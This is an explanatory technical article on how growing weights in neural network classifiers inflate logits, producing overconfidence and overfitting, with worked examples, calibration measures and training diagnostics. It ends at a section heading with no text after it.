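# Limiting weight growth to control overconfidence and overfitting in neural network training

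## How the size of the weights sets a classifier's confidence

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, a large set of numbers, until its outputs fit a set of examples. In a classifier, the weights tend to keep growing after the outputs fit, which makes the predictions more confident without making more of them correct. To counter overconfidence and overfitting, people add a penalty that shrinks the weights slightly at every training step or set a hard limit on their overall size. The two problems often occur together but need separate definitions, both of which depend on how the size of the weights affects the probabilities the classifier outputs.

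### From weights to probabilities

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and picks one class from a fixed list. A language model is also a classifier, and its classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next, often tens of thousands of them. The input passes through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, usually adds learned numbers called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

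The last layer produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Logits of 3, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability, here 0.844, is its confidence. Confidence matters because someone has to act on the prediction. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argues that a model should output its confidence so that people can tell a random guess from a prediction worth trusting.

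The usual measure of how bad the probabilities are during training is the log loss (also called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. In the example above, the loss is 0.17 if the first class is correct and 3.17 if the third is. Gradient descent calculates how a slight increase in each weight would change the average loss over the training examples, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times, and one full pass through the training examples is called an epoch.

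Gradient descent doesn't use the error rate, the share of examples the network misclassifies. A tiny change in one weight almost never changes a prediction, so the slope of the error rate is almost always zero. Training lowers the log loss instead, and the error rate usually falls with it. To learn how the network does on new inputs, developers test it on held-out data, examples that gradient descent never uses.

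### Scaling the logits, scaling the weights

Double the logits 3, 1 and 0 and the probabilities become 0.980, 0.018 and 0.002. The prediction is the same and the confidence has gone from 0.844 to 0.980. This holds in general, and a formula in *No Free Efficiency* (2026) makes it easy to see. Write Δ_j for the gap between the largest logit and the logit of some other class j. Then

confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ_j exp(−Δ_j))

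where the sum runs over the other classes. Multiplying all logits by a constant above 1 keeps their order, so the predicted class stays put. It also widens every gap, which shrinks every term in the sum and raises the confidence. (The one exception is a dead tie between all classes, which scaling leaves alone.)

Scaling the logits is also known as changing the temperature T, a number that divides all logits before the softmax. Raising T above 1 lowers confidence, which approaches 1/K for K classes as T increases, while a T near zero pushes confidence towards 1. Doubling the logits is the same as setting T to 0.5, so growing weights can have the same effect as a falling temperature. Practitioners often fit a temperature after training to correct a finished network's confidence.

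The link is cleanest in a ReLU network without biases. ReLU passes a positive factor straight through: ReLU(c·x) = c·ReLU(x) for any c above zero. Multiply the first layer's weights by c and its outputs grow by c. The second layer receives inputs c times as large and multiplies them by weights that are also c times as large, so its outputs grow by c². After L layers the logits have grown by c to the power L. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, take this property as the definition of a homogeneous network of order L:

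Φ(cθ; x) = c^L · Φ(θ; x)

with θ for all the weights, x for the input and Φ for the output.

Because the exponent is the number of layers, a small increase in the weights can greatly enlarge a deep network's logits. For example, if a ten-layer network with two classes produces logits that differ by 2, its confidence is 1/(1 + e^−2), or 0.881. Making every weight 10 percent larger multiplies the logits by 1.1^10, about 2.59, which widens the gap to 5.19 and raises the confidence to 0.994. The weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, rises by only 10 percent. Doubling this network's logits would take a rise of about 7 percent in the norm.

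In such a network, the direction of the weight vector alone determines which class scores highest, as Lyu and Li point out, and its length scales the margin. A network that already classifies every training example correctly can therefore lower its training loss by lengthening the vector. *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2023) derives this effect for weights that scale the logits by α. The loss on an example is close to the sum of exp(−αΔ) over the wrong classes, where Δ is the gap between the correct class's unscaled logit and the wrong class's. This sum falls towards zero as α grows, while training accuracy stays at 100 percent.

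The norm is still only a proxy for the logit scale, the typical size of the logits. Doubling one layer's weights and halving another's in a bias-free ReLU network leaves the outputs unchanged but generally changes the norm. An experiment by Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, separates the two quantities more directly. Truong trained small networks to add numbers modulo a prime, a task on which held-out accuracy can jump long after the network has fitted the training data ("grokking"). Holding the weight norm 15 percent above its baseline made that delay about 3.4 times as long. Truong then kept the norm at the raised value and divided the logits by a fixed temperature throughout training. This returned the logit scale to its baseline and removed 83 percent of the extra delay for one prime and 89 percent for another. Under log loss, then, most of the norm's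 effect on the delay came through the logit scale. With squared error, the norm had no effect through the logit scale. These were tiny networks on an artificial task, and the experiment measured a delay in generalization, not confidence.

### Calibration

A classifier should be calibrated, meaning that its confidence should match how often it is right. Of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. A classifier that is right 99 times in 100 should be about 0.99 confident, so high confidence is not a fault in itself.

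The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute it by sorting n predictions into M bins of equal width according to their confidence. In each bin B_m they take the accuracy, acc, and the average confidence, conf, and then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

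Suppose 100 predictions fall into two bins. Sixty have a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85, a gap of 0.10. Forty have a confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.65, a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

Overconfidence is a simpler measure, defined as average confidence on new data minus accuracy on the same data, when the difference is positive. In the example, average confidence is 0.85 and accuracy is 0.77, so overconfidence is 0.08, the same as the ECE. The two are equal only because confidence exceeds accuracy in both bins. If the classifier had been right 75 percent of the time in the second bin, overconfidence would be 0.04, but the ECE would still be 0.08 because the formula ignores the sign of each gap. A useless classifier can also have a low ECE. For example, one that assigns 0.1 to each of ten equally common classes has an ECE of zero.

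Guo and colleagues (2017) found that better accuracy could come with much worse calibration. On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, a five-layer network of an older design got 44.9 percent of test images wrong with an ECE of 4.9 percent. A 110-layer network got 27.8 percent wrong with an ECE of 16.5 percent. Results since then have been more mixed. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues note in *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) that large models that see each training example once are often well calibrated. Training for many epochs still tends to produce miscalibration, as does fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a narrower task.

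### Overconfidence and overfitting

Overfitting occurs when held-out performance worsens while training performance improves. It is a trend over the course of training, whereas overconfidence means that average confidence exceeds accuracy at a single moment, so either can occur without the other. If a network's held-out error rises from 10 to 15 percent as its training error falls, it has overfitted. But if its average held-out confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.85 over the same period, its confidence still matches its accuracy, so it is not overconfident. A network can also be overconfident from early in training while every held-out measure is still improving.

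Overfitting can be divided further, because "performance" can mean the log loss or the error rate. In the ten-layer network, one can change without the other. Suppose every prediction has a logit gap of 2 and 88 percent of the held-out predictions are right, which makes the network almost perfectly calibrated. Then suppose all the weights grow by 10 percent.

| | Original weights | Weights 10% larger |
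|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.881 | 0.994 |
| Log loss on a correct prediction | 0.127 | 0.006 |
| Log loss on a wrong prediction | 2.127 | 5.193 |
| Average held-out log loss | 0.367 | 0.628 |
| Held-out error rate | 12% | 12% |

If the network classifies every training example correctly, its training loss is the one in the second row, which improves. The held-out log loss gets much worse because 12 percent of the predictions are now heavily penalized for being confidently wrong. The error rate does not change, so the network has overfitted as measured by log loss but not as measured by error rate.

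Something similar happens in real training runs, and it can go further. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 and cut the learning rate tenfold at epoch 250. Test error and test log loss both dropped immediately. Over the remaining epochs, log loss rose again while the error rate kept falling, from 29 to 27 percent. Stopping at the lowest log loss would have given better probabilities but a higher error rate.

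Berta and colleagues split a classifier's expected log loss exactly into calibration error and refinement error. Calibration error is the part that the best possible relabelling of the output probabilities would remove. Refinement error is the rest, and it reflects how well the network tells the classes apart. In the table, all of the rise from 0.367 to 0.628 is calibration error. The two terms reach their minima at different points in training, so the epoch with the lowest held-out loss minimizes neither.

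In one simple model, refinement error and calibration error depend directly on the weights. The model uses a single weight vector to separate two classes, each a Gaussian cloud of points. Refinement error depends only on how well the vector's direction matches the ideal one, and this match is called the expertise level. The confidence level is the vector's length relative to the spread of the data. Calibration is perfect when the two levels are equal, but ordinary training does not force them to be.

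All these comparisons need held-out data, because a network that has fitted its training set classifies almost every training example correctly, with confidence close to 100%, and so looks perfectly calibrated on that set. Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*. They trained a small image classifier with Muon, an optimizer that evens out the size of its updates across directions. The ECE fell to nearly zero on the training images, but the network stayed badly overconfident on test images.

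### Which weights count when a network has normalization

Few networks in current use are plain stacks of bias-free ReLU layers, and each departure from that design makes the c^L rule inexact. *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues, 2022) covers the common cases. In a two-layer network with biases, multiplying every weight and bias by c scales the part of the output that passes through both layers by c², but the final bias only by c. The logits no longer grow in proportion, so the predicted class can change when two logits are close. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also combine terms that grow at different rates. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) shows that the theory built on the rule extends to a broad class of networks that follow it approximately,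 including residual networks.

A normalization step takes the outputs of a layer, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Batch normalization computes these statistics over a batch of examples, and layer normalization computes them over the units of a layer for a single example. The outputs 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do 10, 20 and 30. The layer is therefore scale-invariant, meaning that multiplying its weights by a constant has no effect on anything downstream, apart from the effect of a tiny number that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. Van Laarhoven (2017) points out in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* that under layer normalization the constant must multiply the layer's whole weight matrix, whereas under batch normalization each unit's weights can scale separately.

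After dividing, the normalization step multiplies each value by a learned number, the gain, and adds a learned shift. In a ReLU network, enlarging an inner layer's gains and shifts by the same factor also has no effect on the logit scale, because the next normalization divides the factor out. Only the parameters applied after the last division can set the logit scale. These are the gains and shifts of the last normalization and the parameters of the final layer. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (2024) similarly describes most weights in a modern network as scale-invariant, with the output layer as the exception because normalization does not usually follow it. For ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, the analysis by Kunin and colleagues narrows the parameters that set the logit scale to the last layer's weights and biases.

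So the total weight norm of a normalized network can double without changing its confidence. The norm of a scale-invariant layer's weights does affect learning speed, because it changes how much a step of a given length changes their direction.

Transformers, the design behind current language models, normally normalize the final hidden vector and then multiply it by an output matrix with one row per token. Their inner matrices are not all strictly scale-invariant, because each block adds its output to a running sum, and enlarging one block's weights changes its share of that sum. But the final normalization removes the sum's overall length. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, prove that with this normalization in place, lengthening the hidden vector cannot reduce the loss. When they removed the normalization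 from small language models without restraining the scale in another way, the logits grew rapidly.

That leaves the last gains and the output matrix. Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026), in *Training nGPT*, observe that the length of each row in that matrix is a separate logit scale for its token. Their design, nGPT, forces the rows and the hidden vector to length 1, so every unscaled logit lies between −1 and 1. With 50,000 tokens, even a logit of 1 for the right token and −1 for all the others would give a confidence of only about 0.00015. To reach 0.9, the model would have to multiply the logits by at least 6.5. nGPT therefore learns a multiplier for each token.

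Large weights can also lower confidence. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes "confidence neurons" in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Their unusually large output weights lengthen the hidden vector, but in a direction that adds nearly the same amount to every token's logit. The last normalization then divides the whole vector by its greater length, which shrinks the components that distinguish between tokens. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the distribution over them flattens, so shrinking these weights would make the model more confident.

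## Why training keeps enlarging the weights

Log loss reaches zero only if the correct class gets a probability of exactly 1, which softmax never produces from finite logits. So even after a network classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent keeps enlarging its weights for as long as training continues, though more and more slowly.

### A loss with no finite minimum

The simplest case is logistic regression, a network with one layer and two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. It has a weight vector w and gives class +1 the probability 1/(1 + exp(−w·x)) for an input x. The correct class's logit minus the wrong one's is q = y(w·x). The classifier is right when q is positive, and its loss is log(1 + exp(−q)). A training set is linearly separable if some w makes q positive for every example. Training sets are almost always separable when the inputs have more dimensions than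 there are examples.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that no finite w minimizes the loss on such data. Let u be any vector that separates the data. Moving w slightly in the direction of u raises q for every example and so lowers every example's loss. The loss therefore slopes downhill along u at every finite w, so no finite w can be a minimum. With a small enough learning rate, gradient descent brings the loss towards zero, which requires every q, and therefore the norm of w, to grow without limit. The same is true of any other optimizer that drives the log loss to zero.

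The weights stop growing if the classifier gets some training examples wrong. Suppose ten training examples share the same input, nine labelled +1 and one labelled −1. The total loss is lowest when the classifier gives +1 a probability of 0.9, which needs a logit gap of log 9, or about 2.2. With a larger gap, the extra loss on the one exception outweighs the reduction on the other nine. Log loss is therefore lowest when confidence matches accuracy on the training data. When training accuracy is 100 percent, the matching confidence is 1, which would require infinite weights.

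The same balance governs deep networks that follow the c^L rule. Lyu and Li calculate how fast the norm changes under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For two classes and log loss, their argument gives

d‖θ‖²/dt = 2L · Σ_n q_n / (1 + exp(q_n))

where the sum runs over the training examples. Every correct prediction adds a positive term and every wrong one a negative term. If all the gaps have size 2, a correct prediction adds 0.24 and a wrong one subtracts 1.76, so one mistake offsets about seven correct predictions. That is also the ratio of right to wrong predictions at an accuracy of 0.881, which is the confidence that a gap of 2 produces. The norm grows while training accuracy exceeds confidence. Once the last training mistake has gone, every term is positive.

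Some weights can grow without limit even if training accuracy never reaches 100 percent. *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018) splits any training set into two parts. An example belongs to the separable part if some change of direction raises its q without lowering the q of any other example. Gradient descent enlarges the weights indefinitely along directions that fit this part, while the component of w that fits the remaining examples settles at a finite optimum. For example, if a word occurs in only three of a spam filter's training messages, all of them spam, its weight will keep growing even if the filter misclassifies many other messages.

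### Growth at the pace of a logarithm

The speed is easiest to work out for one example with x = 1 and y = +1, so that q equals w. The slope of the loss is −1/(1 + e^w), which is minus the probability of the wrong class. Gradient flow therefore changes w at the rate

dw/dt = 1 / (1 + e^w)

Rearranging gives (1 + e^w) dw = dt. Integrating from w = 0 at t = 0 gives

w + e^w = t + 1

For large t, the exponential term dominates the left side, so w is close to log t. In ordinary gradient descent, t corresponds to the learning rate times the number of steps.

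| t | w | Confidence | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.898 | 0.107 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.990 | 0.0103 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.9990 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

Reaching w = 9.2 takes a hundred times as long as reaching 4.6, and doubling w again would take until t is about 100 million. But this slowdown does little to prevent overconfidence, because confidence gets close to 1 early. At a learning rate of 0.1, the classifier reaches 0.99 after about 1,000 steps.

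### The direction settles while the norm diverges

With many examples, training also has to determine the direction of the weight vector. For a linear classifier, q divided by the norm of w is the distance from a correctly classified example to the decision boundary. The smallest such distance in the training set is the margin. The maximum-margin separator is the direction that makes the margin largest, and a hard-margin support vector machine computes the same solution.

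Soudry and colleagues prove that on separable data gradient descent follows

w(t) = ŵ · log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a q of at least 1. It points in the maximum-margin direction, and its length is 1 divided by the margin. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every data set and grows no faster than log log t for the exceptions. The weight norm therefore goes to infinity while the direction converges to the maximum-margin separator, whatever the starting point. A narrower margin makes the norm grow faster, but q on the training examples closest to the boundary grows like log t regardless of the margin.

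The examples closest to the boundary determine the direction because an example's influence on the gradient is 1/(1 + e^q), which shrinks exponentially as q grows. When one example has a q of 1 and another a q of 2, the closer one has about 2.3 times the influence. If the weights grow tenfold, the q values become 10 and 20, and the ratio of their influence rises to about 22,000.

The training loss falls like 1/t, but the distance between the weights' current direction and its limit usually shrinks only like 1/log t. Between t = 100 and t = 10,000, the loss falls by a factor of about 100 while that distance only halves. So the classifier can keep improving long after its training loss looks negligible.

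Held-out log loss behaves differently, because the maximum-margin separator will usually misclassify some new examples. Suppose ŵ gives a held-out example a q of −0.5. Ignoring the remainder, the loss on that example is 2.4 at t = 100 and 4.6 at t = 10,000. Soudry and colleagues show that even one example that ŵ misclassifies makes the held-out loss grow like log t. Meanwhile, the error rate may fall as the direction improves. They argue that the rising loss reflects a larger norm and not a worse model. This is right if only the predicted class matters, but the model has become worse for anyone who relies on its probabilities.

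The result extends to softmax with more than two classes, where each class's weight vector grows like log t. In the experiments by Soudry and colleagues, momentum and random batches did not change the limiting direction. Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, also reached zero training error, but its weights moved in a different direction. Convergence to the maximum-margin direction therefore depends on the optimizer, although the norm grows regardless.

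### What carries over to deep networks

For a homogeneous network of order L, the appropriate measure is the normalized margin, which is the smallest margin q in the training set divided by ‖θ‖^L. Lyu and Li assume that the summed log loss falls below log 2 at some point in training, which guarantees that every training example is classified correctly. They prove that from then on the weight norm goes to infinity, the loss goes to zero, and a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases. The proofs cover gradient flow for ReLU networks, but they cover ordinary gradient descent only for networks with smoother activation functions.

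The norm grows like (log t)^(1/L), so it grows very slowly in a deep network. Between t = 100 and t = 10,000, log t doubles, but the norm of a ten-layer network that follows this rate rises by only about 7 percent, which is enough to double its logits.

In *Theory III*, Banburski, Liao and colleagues (2019) analyze training on a single example. They find that each layer of a deeper network grows more slowly than the one-layer network, but the product of the layers' norms, which sets the logit scale, grows somewhat faster than log t. They also show that the squared norms of all layers increase at the same rate, so no single layer is responsible for the growth.

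In one experiment, Lyu and Li raised the learning rate as the loss fell, to compensate for the shrinking gradient. The training loss of a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, fell below 10^−800 within 9,000 epochs.

The claim about direction becomes weaker in deep networks. Lyu and Li show that any limiting direction satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum of the normalized margin (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions). In a deep network, unlike a linear classifier, points other than the true maximum can also satisfy these conditions. *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (2020) shows that the direction converges, and that in deep linear networks every layer's norm goes to infinity. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) considers one layer of a ReLU network at a time. If the neurons from that layer onwards receive non-zero inputs,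 the layer's limiting weights are a local optimum of the margin problem, but not necessarily the global one.

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* proves, for the closely related loss exp(−q), that networks that only approximately obey the c^L rule have the same growth rates. The theorem requires that the network's departure from the rule grow more slowly with the weights than its output does, and that training reach a loss that is small compared with that departure. The second condition is stricter than 100 percent training accuracy. For normalized networks, Soudry and colleagues point out that their linear theorem applies to the last layer once its inputs are separable and have stopped changing, conditions that normalization can approximately bring about.

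### What unlimited growth does to calibration

Growing weights do no harm if the classifier is also right on all new data, since its high confidence is then justified. The harm comes when labels are partly random. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, analyse this case. Their inputs x follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ, and the labels follow a logistic model with an unknown true vector w*:

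P(y | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−y · x·w*))

No classifier can predict these labels perfectly, and the best possible probabilities come from w*. The data have at least as many dimensions as there are training examples (the model is "overparameterized"), so the training set is linearly separable even though the population is not. Gradient descent can then fit the random part of the labels too.

Wu and colleagues define calibration error as

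C(w) = E |p(w; x) − P(y = 1 | x)|²

where p(w; x) is the probability the classifier gives to class +1. This is stricter than the ECE, because C(w) is zero only if the probability is right for practically every input. The measure is also tied to the log loss. Under this data model, C(w) is at most half the excess log loss, meaning the amount by which the population log loss exceeds its lowest possible value. If the excess is 0.02, C(w) is at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of at most 0.1 in the probabilities.

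With suitable early stopping, gradient descent brings the excess log loss to zero as the number of training examples n increases, and with it the calibration error. The proof relies on an inequality that holds for any comparison vector u, with a small learning rate η and training loss L̂:

‖w_t − u‖² / (2ηt) + L̂(w_t) ≤ L̂(u) + ‖u‖² / (2ηt)

As long as the training loss of w_t is no lower than that of u, w_t lies within ‖u‖ of u, so its length is at most 2‖u‖. Let u be w* (or a truncated version, if w* has infinite norm). If training stops as soon as the loss drops to the level u achieves on the same data, the weights are still short. By standard results, a short weight vector has a similar log loss on training data and new data.

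The theorem shows that a good stopping time exists, but this stopping rule requires knowing w*, which is unknown in practice. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (2026) obtains a similar norm bound, 4‖w*‖ + 1, for a data model in which a linear classifier may be unable to express the true probabilities.

Wu and colleagues show that the outcome is very different without stopping. For any sequence of weight vectors whose norm goes to infinity while its direction converges, the population log loss grows without limit and the calibration error stays above exp(−c·s), where c is a constant and s is the standard deviation of the true logits x·w*. Nearly every predicted probability approaches 0 or 1, while the true probabilities lie in between. An input whose true probability is 0.8 and whose predicted probability is 1 contributes a squared error of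 0.04, however large the training set was. The theorem holds for every limiting direction, including that of w*, so finding the ideal decision boundary would not correct the probabilities.

Rescaling the logits after training could reduce such confidence, but it could not change the error rate, which depends only on the direction of the weights. Wu and colleagues show that fitting every training label can damage the direction too. They study problems with n training examples and roughly n log n dimensions, where only a few directions carry information about the label. Any classifier that fits all the training labels then has an error rate above the lowest possible one by at least an amount proportional to 1/√(log n). Halving this lower bound requires quadrupling log n, which means going from 1,000 examples to 10^12. The number of examples needed therefore grows exponentially with the accuracy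 required, but only polynomially for early-stopped gradient descent. If the norm of w* and the total variance of the inputs stay bounded, the upper bound on the excess error of early stopping halves with about 16 times as many examples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Fitting every label does not always ruin accuracy, however. Earlier theoretical work identified high-dimensional problems on which the maximum-margin classifier predicts new labels well, and Wu and colleagues note that their results are compatible with that work. A classifier can have a low error rate on those problems and still be badly calibrated.

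Wu and colleagues illustrate the theory with a simulation of 1,000 training examples in 2,000 dimensions. The variance of the i-th dimension is 1/i², and the true vector has a weight of 1 on the first 100 dimensions and 0 on the rest. The true logits therefore have a standard deviation of about 1.3, so the labels are very noisy. During gradient descent, the population log loss and the error rate both nearly reach their lowest possible values. Continued training then causes overfitting, and both rise as the classifier begins to fit every training label. Wu and colleagues also compare the path of gradient descent with the solutions that a penalty on the weights produces.

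### Overconfidence without unlimited growth

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, prove that even a small model with plenty of data can be miscalibrated. The common explanation of overconfidence, that large networks can memorize their training data and then enlarge their weights to reduce the loss, is therefore incomplete.

They study logistic regression without any penalty on the weights. The inputs are standard Gaussian with d dimensions, the labels come from a true logistic model, and n is much larger than d. The training data are then not separable, and the loss has a finite minimum ŵ. For each probability p they measure the calibration error

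Δ_p = p − P(Y = 1 | the classifier predicts p)

which is positive when the classifier is overconfident. The theorem concerns the limit in which n and d both go to infinity with a fixed ratio d/n. When this ratio is small enough, Δ_p is positive at every p between 0.5 and 1, and its size is about C_p · d/n for a positive constant C_p. With 100 times as many examples as dimensions, the overconfidence is small, but it always has the same sign.

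The cause is estimation error in both the length and the direction of ŵ. Let σ be the logistic function, θ the angle between ŵ and the true vector w*, and Z a standard Gaussian variable. Then

Δ_p = p − E σ( (‖w*‖/‖ŵ‖) · cos θ · σ⁻¹(p) + sin θ · ‖w*‖ · Z )

Suppose the true vector has length 1, the fitted one has length 1.2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9. When the classifier predicts 0.9, the true probability averages only 0.83. It would average 0.86 if only the length were wrong, and 0.87 if only the direction were wrong. An imperfect direction therefore causes overconfidence even when the length is right. For predictions of 0.9 to be calibrated despite the error in direction, the fitted vector would have to be shorter than the true one, at about 0.87.

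Classical statistics keeps the number of dimensions fixed while the number of examples goes to infinity, and in that limit the calibration error is about equally likely to be positive or negative. Bai and colleagues argue that a fixed ratio of dimensions to examples describes practice better. Their simulations support the theorem at ordinary sizes. With 100 dimensions and 400 to 10,000 examples, the fitted classifier was overconfident at every sample size, and more so with fewer examples.

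They also trained a softmax classifier directly on the pixels of five classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier was trained on 25,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, and it was overconfident on test images. They then replaced the labels with ones drawn at random from the fitted classifier's probabilities, so that the model exactly matched how the labels were generated. The overconfidence got worse, which rules out a mismatch between model and data as the only cause.

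However, overconfidence is not mathematically inevitable. Bai and colleagues construct a replacement for the logistic function that makes the fitted classifier underconfident, but in their simulation the classifier was underconfident only for probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51.

Keeping the weights from growing without limit is therefore not always enough to prevent overconfidence, since a finite norm can still be too large given how accurate the weights' direction is. Bai and colleagues remark that a penalty on the squared norm will generally reduce the calibration error in their model, provided it shortens ŵ without turning it too far from w*. They add that the penalty strength that is best for calibration may not be best for accuracy.

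## Detecting overconfidence and overfitting in a training run

Held-out log loss can rise because the model has become overconfident or because it separates the classes less well. Rescaling the logits corrects only the overconfidence. The loss curve alone doesn't show which problem is present, but a few additional measurements at each evaluation do, and they take little compute.

### What to log at each evaluation

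The measurements need a fixed held-out set, so that a change between two evaluations comes from the network and not from the sample. Berta and colleagues reserved 10 percent of the training images in their experiments. A fixed sample of training examples is useful for comparison, with data augmentation and other training-time noise switched off. At each evaluation, log:

- the log loss and error rate on both sets
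- average held-out confidence minus held-out accuracy, with its sign
- average confidence on the held-out examples that the network gets wrong
- the logit scale, for instance the median gap between the largest and second-largest logit
- the weight norm of each layer, with the output layer and the last normalization's gains listed separately
- the temperature that minimizes the held-out log loss, and the log loss at that temperature

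The gap between logits is a better measure of their scale than their raw values, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Fitting the temperature takes a small calculation on stored logits. Write β for 1/T. The held-out log loss is a convex function of β, and its slope is

dL/dβ = average over examples of ( Σ_k p_k z_k − z_y )

where z_y is the logit of the correct class and the p_k are the probabilities at that β. A positive slope means that β is too large. Berta and colleagues find the point of zero slope by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval and keeps the half where the slope changes sign. In their benchmark this was faster than four existing implementations and gave an equal or lower test loss.

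A fitted temperature above 1 indicates overconfidence, and one below 1 indicates underconfidence. The log loss at the fitted temperature estimates the refinement error, and the raw loss minus this value estimates the calibration error. For the earlier ten-layer network whose weights grew by 10 percent, the best temperature is 2.6, and applying it removes the entire rise in held-out loss. On real data the split is approximate, because a single temperature can't correct a network that is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others. The remaining calibration error is then counted as refinement error.

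Evaluations should be frequent, especially during fine-tuning. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports fine-tuning language models for ten epochs and measuring their prediction rejection ratio, which is how well confidence separates good outputs from bad ones, after each epoch. The ratio fell by as much as 0.290 between consecutive epochs. Rescaling the confidence scores would not reverse such a fall, because it leaves the ranking of the outputs unchanged.

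### Reading the patterns

| Held-out pattern | Likely cause | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss rises while the error rate falls; fitted temperature climbs above 1 | Confidence is growing faster than accuracy | Continue while the loss at the fitted temperature falls, then rescale the logits; or limit their growth in the next run |
| Log loss and error rate both rise; so does the loss at the fitted temperature | The network is getting worse at telling the classes apart | Return to an earlier checkpoint; add data or regularize more strongly |
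| Confidence is below accuracy; fitted temperature is below 1 | The network is underconfident | Relax any limit on weights or outputs, or rescale the logits |
| Weight norms grow while logit gaps stay flat | Scale-invariant layers are growing | Nothing for confidence; check whether learning is slowing down |

The error rate is often too noisy to separate the top two rows. On 1,000 held-out examples, an error rate near 25 percent has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The loss at the fitted temperature depends on the full probabilities, so it can change even when few predictions flip. Berta and colleagues used this loss to choose the final epoch of image classifiers. This led to a lower test log loss than choosing by raw held-out loss, even when they fitted a temperature to both networks afterwards. Choosing by held-out accuracy worked less consistently. On tables of mixed numerical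 and categorical data, choosing by the loss at the fitted temperature helped on most datasets with at least 10,000 examples, but results on smaller ones were noisier.

*Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) describes a small classifier whose validation loss and accuracy both got worse late in training. Validation loss was lowest around epochs 4 to 6 and then rose to 1.1255. Between epochs 6 and 9, training loss fell by more than 60 percent while validation accuracy fell from 74.77 to 73.60 percent. The paper recommends stopping near the lowest validation loss, which is reasonable here because later epochs brought no gain in accuracy. But the accuracy drop is only about one point, and much of the rise in loss may be due to overconfidence. Fitting a temperature would have shown how much of the rise overconfidence explains.

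### The two experiments behind the diagnosis

The first pattern in the table comes from a CIFAR-100 run by Guo and colleagues, in which test log loss rose while the error rate kept falling. They concluded that a large network can overfit in its probabilities without overfitting in its predicted classes, but said they could not claim to have shown what causes miscalibration.

In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs, cutting the learning rate tenfold after epochs 150 and 250. After epoch 150, the average test loss and the ECE both rose markedly. Loss kept falling on the test images that the network classified correctly, so the whole increase came from the misclassified ones. The predicted distributions became more peaked in both groups, which means that the network was becoming more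 confident in its wrong predictions. A training log should therefore include the average confidence on wrong predictions.

Mukhoti and colleagues also tracked the norm of the last layer's weights. They compared this network with three others trained on focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently. The ordinary network's norm started below the others' and rose above them between epochs 150 and 250, as its calibration got worse. The timing fits the explanation that growing weights inflate the logits, but the researchers did not test this by holding the norm fixed.

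Stopping early at the checkpoint with the best validation expected calibration error (ECE) gave a lower test ECE than training fully, but a significantly higher test error. So when log loss rises while the error rate falls, it usually makes more sense to keep training and correct the network's confidence separately.

### What more recent models do

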